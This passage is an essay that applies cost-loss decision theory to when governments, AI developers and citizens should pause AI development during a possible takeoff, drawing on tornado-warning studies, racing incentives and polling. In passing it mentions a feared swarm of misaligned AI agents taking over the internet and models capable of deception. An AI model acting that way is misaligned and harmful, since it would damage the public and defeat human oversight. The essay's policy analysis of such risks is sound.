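All of these thresholds assume that a government can stop AI development soon after it decides to. Westover (2026) disputes this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project. The paper criticizes a popular proposal that would require a company to halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe to deploy. Westover compares the proposal to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

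In the three-choice model, w rises when a pause is hard to arrange in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeoff becomes unstoppable after 12 months, that clear evidence will take four months, and that arranging a pause takes another six. A government that waits for the evidence before arranging the pause has two months to spare. But if there is a 30% chance that the arrangements take nine months, waiting has a 30% chance of losing everything. This makes w 0.3 and lowers the threshold from 100%, its value when waiting is harmless, to 25%. A government that starts arranging the pause now would finish in time even if the arrangements took nine months.

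Westover gives two reasons to expect a pause to take effect slowly. Companies and countries find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, but a company can show that it is serious by making real sacrifices now. And if a danger sign triggers the pause without warning, there may be too little time left to reach an international agreement.

Waiting for danger signs before pausing can also make those signs rarer. Westover argues that if a bad result could halt a company's work, the company has a reason to release fewer models and to avoid tests in which they might misbehave. People would then know less about what the models can do. In signal detection terms, the rule would lower the d′ of the evidence it relies on.

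The cliff analogy works less well for someone who doubts that there is a cliff ahead. However bad the brakes are, they can only lower the threshold back to the basic 10%, so the argument gives a minister with a 5% credence no reason to order a full pause. Westover thinks the evidence already shows that development at maximum speed is unsafe, and cites recent security failures at AI companies. Those failures are mainly evidence about how badly a takeoff might go, which belongs in L, and provide little evidence about whether one has begun.

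Westover also concedes part of the case for waiting. More capable models might help companies secure their systems, so it could be better to pause once they can. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* similarly allows that safety research may be more productive later, but a late pause can't remove the danger people have already faced.

Governments can shorten the braking distance without pausing. They can pass the necessary law in advance, train inspectors and agree with other countries on how to verify a halt. September's white paper calls for something like this, including ways to pause certain AI work if needed. If such preparations cost 0.1 and reduced w from 0.3 to 0.1 (illustrative figures again), they would save an expected 4p for anyone who planned to wait, so they would be worth their cost at any credence above 2.5%.

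## How false alarms affect later warnings

So far, the only cost of a false alarm has been the cost of the pause itself. But if officials lift a pause because nothing happened, people may also be slower to act on the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours ignored him when a wolf finally came. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a case in the American town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm kept going off when there was no danger. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident no longer trusts the alarm and would wait to find out whether it was real.

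### Adding lost credibility to the threshold

Let K be the value that later warnings lose when a pause turns out to be a false alarm. The false alarm then costs C + K, while a justified pause still costs C. Pausing is cheaper when

C + (1 − p)K < peL

and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

**p\* = (C + K) / (K + eL)**

With C = 2, full protection and K = 3, the threshold is 5/23, or about 22%, more than twice the basic 10%.

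To see what a K of 3 means, suppose that takeoff has not begun but has a 50% chance of beginning later, and that governments will pause only if a credible warning persuades them. If takeoff did begin, a perfect warning would avoid the regret of a miss, which is 18, so the warning is worth 9 on average. If a false alarm today makes governments a third less likely to heed that warning, K is 3. If the chance of a later takeoff is only 10%, K is 0.6 and the threshold is about 13%. People who expect a takeoff but think it is still some way off therefore have the most reason to protect their credibility.

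Unlike C, K also grows with the stakes. When L is 580, the figure for a 5% chance of extinction, the basic threshold is 0.3%. A later warning would also protect against a loss of 580, so under the same assumptions K is about 96, which raises the threshold to 14.5%. If a false alarm made governments only 1% less likely to listen, K would be about 3 and the threshold 0.8%. For anyone who thinks the potential loss is enormous, the size of the cry-wolf effect can matter far more than the economic cost of a pause.

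This assumes that people can tell a false alarm from a pause that worked, but they may not be able to, because the catastrophe doesn't happen in either case. If people treat every pause as a false alarm, K is lost either way and the threshold becomes (C + K)/(eL), or 25% in the running example.

### Warning people who may not listen

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, built the cry-wolf effect into the cost–loss model. They begin with the fable, assuming that responding to a cry costs the village $60 (six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour) and that a wolf costs it $600 (three sheep worth $200 each). The cost–loss ratio is 10%, as in the running example, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of one. Up to 90% of his cries could then be false, but the villagers gave up on him when about two-thirds had been.

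In the model, a forecaster issues a warning when the probability p of bad weather exceeds a cut-off, and only a fraction of people act on it. Those who act pay C, and the others face an expected loss of pL. If that fraction were fixed, the best cut-off would still be C/L. But Roulston and Smith assume that people are more likely to act when fewer warnings are false alarms. A higher cut-off therefore leaves people unwarned on days of moderate danger, but more of them act on the most dangerous days.

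The simplest version assumes that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and that the share of people who act equals the cut-off, so a forecaster who warns at 30% persuades 30% of people. The best cut-off is then

**[2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3**

where c is the cost–loss ratio. When c is close to zero, this is 1/√3, or 58%. At the running example's ratio of 10%, it is 59%. With a loss of 20, a forecaster who warns at 10% leaves people with an average cost of 9.2, because only a tenth of them act. Warning at 59% lowers the average cost to 6.6. If everyone acted on every warning, a cut-off of 10% would lower it to 1.9, so raising the cut-off recovers only part of what distrust costs.

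The UK Met Office used a probability cut-off of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high for events with low cost–loss ratios. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it. Their model gives a similar cut-off, 58%, but the match is weak evidence for the model because they chose the link between cut-off and compliance for its simplicity and acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* also classes the Met Office's service as heuristic, meaning that its warnings do not follow transparently from stated probabilities and losses.

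A more general version of the model varies people's tolerance of false alarms and makes high-probability forecasts rarer. Raising the cut-off helps most when confident forecasts are fairly common and people are only moderately intolerant. In that case, at a cost–loss ratio of 1%, the best cut-off is about 30% and can more than halve the average cost. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, raising the cut-off lowers the average cost by less than 5%, because people act only on near-certain warnings, which are rare. Takeoff looks more like the second case, since the evidence so far rarely justifies near-certainty.

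The 58% cut-off is for announcing danger to people who may ignore the announcement. A decision-maker who can order and enforce a pause, such as a minister, should still use the threshold that includes K. The higher cut-off is more relevant to an expert panel whose warnings companies are free to ignore, but even such a panel would do better to publish its probability. Roulston and Smith give a reason beyond the usual ones: a forecaster who issues only yes-or-no warnings must also guess how well the audience will tolerate false alarms.

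### What tornado warnings show

Studies of the cry-wolf effect use two statistics that are easy to confuse. The false-alarm rate, used earlier to compare signals, is the share of quiet days on which forecasters issue a warning. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false. When the danger is rare, a low false-alarm rate can still produce a high false-alarm ratio. For the minister with a 2% prior and a signal with a d′ of 2, the best cut-off gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. In a thousand such situations, that would mean about 31 false alarms and 11 correct warnings, for a ratio of 74%.

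American tornado warnings have a similar record. *False alarms and close calls* reports a national false alarm ratio of 76% in 2003, though it calls this a "rate", as Roulston and Smith do. The public sees false alarms but has no reason to count the quiet days without a warning, so the ratio better reflects its experience of false alarms.

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equally large effects on casualties. This suggested that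 the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) studied what people did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures don't show. They interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 severe-weather events, with a response rate of only 11%. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The estimate implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any action by about 18%. For example, the share of people who act would fall from 50% to 45%. Trainor and colleagues thought this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, but urged significant caution in interpreting it.

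The interviewees hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings are false alarms. Once other factors were controlled for, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict how frequent people believed false alarms were, and these beliefs did not predict whether they acted. If false alarms do change behaviour, this study does not clearly show how.

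Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical warning. People's beliefs about errors depended partly on how often the system had actually made them in their area. An earlier version of the work, presented in 2013, used an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. What people say they would do in a hypothetical warning may differ from what they do in a real one.

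In four online surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the American Southeast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents reported acting on a past warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted, with the odds rising by about 1% for each percentage point in the perceived ratio. Respondents put the ratio at 39% on average, while the true average for their counties was about 87%.

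| Study | More actual false alarms | More perceived false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No clear effect |
| Ripberger and colleagues | More perceived errors | Less trust, and less willingness to act |
| Lim and colleagues | No clear effect | Slightly more protective action |

Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. The four studies measured different outcomes (casualties, recent actions, intentions and remembered actions), and none assigned false alarms to places at random. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been a false alarm, so there were few reliable warning systems to compare with unreliable ones. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms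 and take shelter more often, which would produce the surprising positive link between false alarms and taking shelter even if false alarms did some harm.

The surveys also show that people don't necessarily resent false alarms. In Lim and colleagues' survey, 58% said that after a false alarm they became more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said they became more critical of future warnings. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. The reason for the error may matter too. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause. A few in that second group spoke of being lied to.

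The tornado evidence makes a cry-wolf effect plausible but doesn't establish its size. A K of zero would be hard to reconcile with the casualty figures, and a very large K with the surveys.

### Giving a probability with the warning

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. A computer program advised each group to salt when the chance of freezing reached a set cut-off, which ranged from 10% to 40% across groups.

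In the group with the lowest cut-off, 38 of the program's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and participants were less likely to follow its advice, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first controlled evidence they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect was moderate. Reducing false alarms slightly, the remedy implied by Roulston and Smith's model, did not significantly improve compliance or decisions. Reducing them a lot made decisions worse because the program then missed many nights when salting was worthwhile. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both compliance and decisions.

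Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the same idea in a simple cost–loss game. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. The loss occurred in half the rounds on average. When protection cost 75 tokens, the best default was to take the risk, as it is for a government that thinks takeoff is unlikely. The table shows how often students made the right choice with different kinds of forecast.

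| Forecast | When they should pay for protection | When they should take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average only | 22% | 77% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

A recommendation alone worked best for keeping students to the default, but a probability was much better at getting them to depart from it. Wrong forecasts of every kind made students less likely to depart from the default later, and the effect was largest when they saw only a recommendation. When protection cost 25 tokens and paying for it was the default, students who had lost confidence in the forecasts fell back on paying. People who stop trusting warnings therefore return to what they would have done without one, which for AI companies is to continue development, rather than becoming reckless in general.

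Bolton and Katok also tried explaining to students how they had calculated the recommendation, but this was a poor substitute for giving them the probability. A government that pauses AI development would therefore do better to publish its credence than to assure people that experts had weighed the costs. If it announces a 25% chance that takeoff has begun, it tells people in advance that three out of four such pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. If publishing the credence reduced K from 3 to 1, the threshold for pausing would fall from 22% to 14%.

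These were students playing for small sums, but volcano researchers reach a similar view. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that compliance erodes most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. It also describes a very expensive false alarm that did little lasting damage to the authorities' reputation. In 1976, officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, but the feared eruption never came. People later judged the evacuation justified. Failures to warn before deadly eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism.

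### How a pause differs from a tornado warning

None of these studies measured whether a false alarm about AI makes people less likely to heed the next warning, so any value of K for AI is a guess. The tornado figures don't transfer directly, because one more false alarm changes a long record very little. Counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. If nine of twelve warnings had been false alarms, one more would raise the false alarm ratio from 75% to 77%. The estimate from Trainor and colleagues implies that the share of people who act would then fall from 50% to about 49%. In the running example, a drop of that size would give a K of about 0.2 and raise the threshold only from 10% to 11%.

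A first AI pause would have no such record behind it, so if it proved unnecessary, every pause so far would have been a false alarm. It would also be far more disruptive than an hour spent in a basement, and people would remember it. The alarm at La Soufrière was also rare and disruptive, but people forgave it. One difference is that people eventually learn whether a volcano was going to erupt. A pause interferes with the process it is meant to guard against, so people could argue for years about whether takeoff had begun.

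Tornado forecasters lose trust when they miss a tornado as well as when they warn of one that never comes, so concern for their reputation gives them reasons both to warn and to hold back. If a missed takeoff were survivable and the resulting loss of credibility were M, the denominator of the threshold would increase by M. If M were also 3, the threshold would fall from 22% to 5/26, or 19%. But if the missed takeoff ended in extinction, M would be zero because there would be no later warnings to protect, and concern for credibility would only raise the threshold.

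Saving credibility for a stronger warning is a reason to ignore a strong one only while the danger is probably still to come. The formula multiplies K by 1 − p, the chance that the alarm is false, so K matters less as evidence of takeoff accumulates. When p is 50%, a K of 3 adds only 1.5 to the expected cost of pausing, while the pause prevents an expected loss of 10.

### The 2023 call for a pause

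The most prominent early warning came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories did not pause, and no catastrophe followed.

Under the cost–loss model, this was not a false alarm, because nobody paused and so nobody incurred the cost C. The letter's signatories also asked for time to deal with the risks of more powerful systems, and did not claim that AI progress had begun to accelerate itself. Still, someone who remembers only that experts demanded a pause and that nothing terrible happened may count it as a false alarm. The tornado surveys suggest that people's perceptions can affect their trust even when those perceptions don't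 match the record.

Amodei now objects to a 2023 pause on the grounds that the models were too weak to learn much from. This objection has little to do with whether the danger was real. Those models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares using them to study alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

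This is a claim about e, the share of the loss that a pause prevents. If a pause in 2023 would have prevented almost nothing, it would have been a bad choice even for someone who was very worried about takeoff. But extra time has uses besides safety research. Governments could have spent six months drafting reporting rules or training inspectors, neither of which requires a model capable of deception. Amodei accepts that more time for public deliberation is valuable now, and it is not obvious why it would have been worthless in 2023. He also runs one of the companies the letter asked to hold back.

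It is hard to tell whether the letter made later warnings less effective. Amodei rejects the 2023 proposal and now wants to slow AI progress, so an early call that seemed mistaken did not stop at least one influential person from supporting a later one. But he has seen Anthropic's internal evidence, which most people have not, and did not need to rely on anyone else's warning. Opinion polls about the speed of AI can't isolate the letter's effect either, because the technology has changed so much since 2023. A better test would be to show people different accounts of past AI warnings, some that failed and some that nobody heeded, and measure how they respond to a new warning.

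## Why developers, governments and the public have different thresholds

People who agree on the probability of a takeoff can still disagree about whether to pause. Suppose an AI developer and a citizen both think there is a 10% chance that takeoff has begun. The developer would lose 2 in business from a pause, and would bear only 5 of the 20 at stake in an unstopped takeoff, because most of the harm would fall on others. Its threshold is 2/5, or 40%, so it continues development. The citizen would lose 0.5 from a pause, perhaps by waiting longer for better products, and would bear the full 20, since a catastrophe could kill them. Their threshold is 0.5/20, or 2.5%, so they want a pause. These figures are illustrative, and each party's are relative to what it has at stake. More evidence would end the disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below 2.5% or above 40%.

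The social cost–loss ratio counts everyone's costs and losses, while a private ratio counts only those of whoever is deciding. If someone bears a share a of the cost and a share b of the loss, their threshold is

**p\* = (a/b) × C/L**

The developer bears all of the cost and a quarter of the loss, so its threshold is four times the basic 10%, or 40%. The citizen bears a quarter of the cost and all of the loss, so the citizen's threshold is 2.5%. Someone who bore 1% of each would still have a threshold of 10%, because having little at stake doesn't distort a decision when the shares are equal.

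### What a developer stands to lose

A developer's share of the loss is small partly because of limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth, say, $1 trillion could pay for that. A disaster as costly as Covid, at 14% of a year's world output, would come to about $17 trillion. The company could pay at most 6% of that, and an even worse disaster would cost its shareholders, as shareholders, nothing extra.

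Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but says liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it can't, because the incentives are misaligned. Basing liability on fault reduces the developer's expected loss further, since a company that took reasonable care and still caused a disaster might owe nothing.

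The people inside the company have no such protection, because extinction would kill them too, so their personal thresholds may be much lower than the company's. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic now consider the companies' strongest internal models too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

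On the cost side, a developer that pauses loses revenue and may fall behind its rivals. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed Anthropic's six-week training delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Because the company is now publicly traded, outside investors share the cost of such decisions. Amodei also values being ahead for a reason unrelated to profit, because he thinks a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards safer practices. He concedes that a company can do this to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues from that concession that if second place is good enough for spreading safe practices, Anthropic has less reason to race for first.

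Caution can also help a developer recruit staff, which offsets some of what it gives up by being cautious. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in it after a few candidates told them this.

### Why pausing together can be cheaper

Suppose that two equally dangerous companies are competing, and that a pause costs a company 2, of which 1.6 comes from falling behind and 0.4 from the delay itself. A company that pauses alone bears the full cost of 2 and prevents half the danger, so its threshold is 2/(0.5 × 5), or 80%, where 5 is the loss from a disaster. If both pause, neither falls behind and all the danger stops, so the threshold for each is 0.4/5, or 8%.

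The next table gives one company's expected cost at a 10% credence, assuming that it gains 1.6 if it gets ahead.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| **Carry on** | −1.35 | 0.5 |

The company is better off carrying on, whatever its rival does. But if both carry on, each has an expected cost of 0.5, compared with 0.4 if both pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example it arises at any credence between 8% and 80%, so both companies could keep racing for a long time even as evidence of takeoff improves. An agreement to pause also needs enforcement. At a 10% credence, a company gains 1.75 by breaking it, so the penalty has to be larger than that.

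Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry as a prisoner's dilemma in July. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly calls the race a collective action problem, and notes that Elon Musk has suggested he joined because the race would happen even without him.

A race can also make pausing alone look dangerous. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposes that a fast takeoff has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and 60% if another company does. If Anthropic dropped out, the risk of a bad outcome would then double from 20% to 40%. The protection fraction, e, would be −1, and no credence in takeoff could justify the pause. If everyone slowed down and the chance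 of success rose to 90% (an illustrative figure), e would be 0.5. But every company can make the same argument for staying in the race. If each believes it is safer than its rivals, they will all keep racing for the sake of safety, even though most of them will be wrong about being safer.

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. He adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require American companies to slow down, even with little time to set up the rules.

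Another scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have every developer pause related work whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. This spreads the cost of pausing, so a company doesn't fall behind its competitors by admitting that it found a danger. In the purely voluntary version, the only penalty for ignoring a pause is public pressure, which would have to be worth more than 1.75 in the example above to deter developers from doing so.

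### Growth, elections and China

A national government bears more of the loss than a company does, since its citizens would be among the victims. A pause also has costs for the government, because slower growth reduces tax revenue and a fall in share prices makes voters poorer. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that shares made up a record third of the country's wealth. A fall in share prices adds little to the social cost of a pause, but a president could still lose re-election over it.

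Elections also shorten the period that politicians care about. If a pause costs 2 before the next election and only half of the potential loss would come by then, officials who consider only that period have a threshold of 2/10, or 20%. But the electoral cost may be negative in some places, where slower data-centre construction could win votes. Local opponents of data centres were among the early campaigners against rapid AI development, and data centres featured prominently in this year's midterm races.

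Rivalry with China raises the threshold more. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said in 2025 that only China had the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI (Fortune, 2025). If losing the lead would cost the government another 3, its threshold rises from 10% to 25%. If Chinese developers also account for 30% of the danger, an American pause prevents a loss of only 14, and the threshold rises to 36%. A pause that also covered China would bring it back to 10%.

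*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, because the room for cooperation grows as governments expect greater losses from uncontrolled AI. In the two-company example, if each side would lose 50 instead of 5, the threshold for pausing alone falls from 80% to 8%. At a 10% credence, each would then pause whatever the other did, and the dilemma would disappear. But governments have to believe that the loss would be that large, and so far they have agreed on much less than a moratorium, such as the hotline with China for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up and Amodei welcomed.

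Officials within one country also disagree. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a public dispute among the president's supporters over whether national security concerns outweigh the need to keep American companies ahead. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together and said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). State legislators may find this easier to support than a president, since nobody will blame them for losing a race with China.

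### The old, the ill and the young

Within the public, the cost of a pause depends heavily on how long a person can wait. On Bostrom's assumption that a successful takeoff would bring very long lives, the personal cost of a one-year pause is mainly the risk of dying during that year. If m is that risk, someone who cares only about their own survival has a threshold of about

**(1 − q) × m / q**

This assumes that a false alarm would delay the medical benefits as much as a justified pause would. If q is 20%, the threshold is four times m.

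| Person | Chance of dying within the year | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Someone in their eighties | 5% | 20% |
| Seriously ill patient | 30% | 120% |

The second and third risks are illustrative. At a 10% credence in takeoff, the 20-year-old should want a pause and the person in their eighties should not. The patient should oppose a pause even if takeoff is certain, because they are more likely to die because of the pause than because of the takeoff.

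Opinion polls don't show this pattern clearly. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of Americans under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older people. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News) reports a poll in which voters aged 65 and over were also more likely than those under 30 to think AI use was moving too fast. But in another Fox News poll, the under-30s were more likely to support a slower pace. Its question offered a choice between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and falling behind is a cost that may matter more to older voters.

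Older people may not expect AI to cure them, or may care more about their grandchildren's future than about living longer themselves. The questions also covered AI in general, including chatbots and lost jobs. The calculation is therefore a better guide to who would be harmed by a pause than to how they will vote.

### What a stated position reveals

If someone opposes a pause, we learn only that their credence is below their threshold. Their credence could be 5% and their threshold 10%, or 50% and 60%. The first person might change their mind after one strong piece of evidence, while the second already thinks takeoff is as likely as not and needs a less disruptive pause. An opponent's credence is a lower limit on their threshold, and a supporter's is an upper limit.

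People's estimates of the risk vary too widely to guess safely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend and the questions differed slightly, so the gap doesn't measure a general difference between the public and researchers. But two people with these estimates could support the same pause even if their thresholds for the probability of catastrophe differed tenfold.

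In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warn that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they do not ask for a pause now (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Preparations require few resources, and in the earlier example they were worthwhile at any credence above 2.5%, so someone with a 3% credence could sign alongside someone with a 30% credence.

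Some signatories went further. Axios quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and saying that survival requires coordination to slow the race. We can infer very little about the other signatories' positions from his comments.

Amodei's position is more informative because he has said he thinks self-improvement has started, so doubt about p can't explain why he opposes a full stop. His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which in the model makes a pause less protective and more costly. His second is that the benefits are great, which raises C₁. His third is that powerful AI can be built safely, which lowers q. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

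Supporting a slowdown while opposing a pause is consistent with the cost–loss rule. Suppose that during a real takeoff a slowdown costs 1 and prevents a loss of 12, while a full pause costs 12 and prevents a loss of 20. Even someone certain of takeoff should choose the slowdown, because the pause costs 11 more and prevents only 8 more. Anyone who wants to change Amodei's mind should therefore argue about how much more a pause would cost and how much more loss it would prevent. Mowshowitz does challenge him on safety, complaining that he asserts without defense that careful work can make the risks very small.

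*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk, who all head AI companies, have mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10% to 25% while continuing development. Someone who thinks that rivals would carry on regardless could find a 25% risk unacceptable and still see no benefit in stopping alone, so continuing development doesn't show that they accept the risk. A better test is whether they would accept an enforceable pause that covered everyone. On the same day in November that Amodei published his proposals, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people, according to VandeHei and Allen.

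Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. He argues that audits and similar requirements have fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. A $10 million requirement, for example, would cost 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year and half the revenue of one earning $20 million. If the rule drove out enough competitors, the large company might profit from it. Its C would then be negative, and it would support the rule even at a credence of zero. If Sacks is right, large companies' support for such rules is not evidence that they believe their own warnings.

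The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A waiting period before using a new frontier model for research falls almost entirely on the leading companies. Amodei has pointed to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which spare companies with annual revenue below $500 million, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from extra costs. Safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and modify, so exempting small companies could also make the rules less protective. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that the firms with the most to lose from a slowdown are lobbying hardest for regulation, which is odd if they expect to profit from a slowdown. Whatever the companies' motives are, whether the rules would be good for society depends on the social C and L.

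### What the polls ask

In September, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 people for the poll. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. These views can't simply be a response to Amodei's September essay, because in early May YouGov had already found 71% saying that AI was advancing too fast.

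Someone can give that answer without a view about takeoff. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted high priority for protecting workers. A person who fears for their job may favour a slowdown even if they are sure AI will never improve itself. Only about half gave high priority to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so most of the public may see a smaller C than the White House does.

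Polls about a pause come closer to measuring the public's threshold, but they still omit what a pause would cost. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites a survey in which about 60% supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause. A supporter who assumed a pause would be free might oppose one that cost a week's income.

None of these questions measured how much risk of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits. A pollster could measure the threshold directly by describing a one-year pause, stating what it would cost each household, and asking how likely a dangerous takeoff would have to be before the respondent would support it. People find small probabilities difficult, so the answers might be unreliable, but asking about several costs would show whether they were consistent. Companies have done little to find out either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*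 (2025) gave one developer's framework zero for public consultation, having found no evidence that the company had asked people what level of risk they would accept.

### One probability for many users

Gringorten wanted forecasters to publish probabilities instead of yes-or-no warnings, so that each user could apply their own cost–loss ratio rather than one chosen for everyone. In 1977 Murphy showed that, whatever a user's ratio, reliable probabilities are worth at least as much to them as yes-or-no warnings.

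Suppose an expert panel thinks there is a 10% chance of takeoff but issues a warning only above 25%. It stays silent, which suits the developer with a 40% threshold but leaves the citizen with a 2.5% threshold unwarned. If the panel lowers its cut-off to 2.5%, the developer gets a warning it has no reason to act on, and may take the next one less seriously. Publishing the 10% estimate serves both, because each can compare it with their own threshold.

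Murphy's result depends on the forecasts being reliable, which nobody can check for takeoff. If the panel says 10% when the evidence supports only 1%, the citizen will want an unnecessary pause. A yes-or-no warning based on the same mistaken estimate would have the same problem and make the mistake harder to notice.

A published probability is most useful for decisions that people can make separately. A laboratory can tighten its security, an investor can sell shares and a hospital can prepare to work without its AI systems, each at its own threshold. But citizens and developers can't decide separately whether to have a pause covering every company, so somebody has to choose a single cost–loss ratio for both.

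### Who should choose the ratio

The choice of method can matter as much as the figures. Suppose a society has one developer and nine citizens, and that the costs and losses from the start of this section are all measured on one scale.

| Method | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total cost divided by total loss | 3.5% |
| Average of everyone's thresholds | 6.25% |
| Majority vote | 2.5% |

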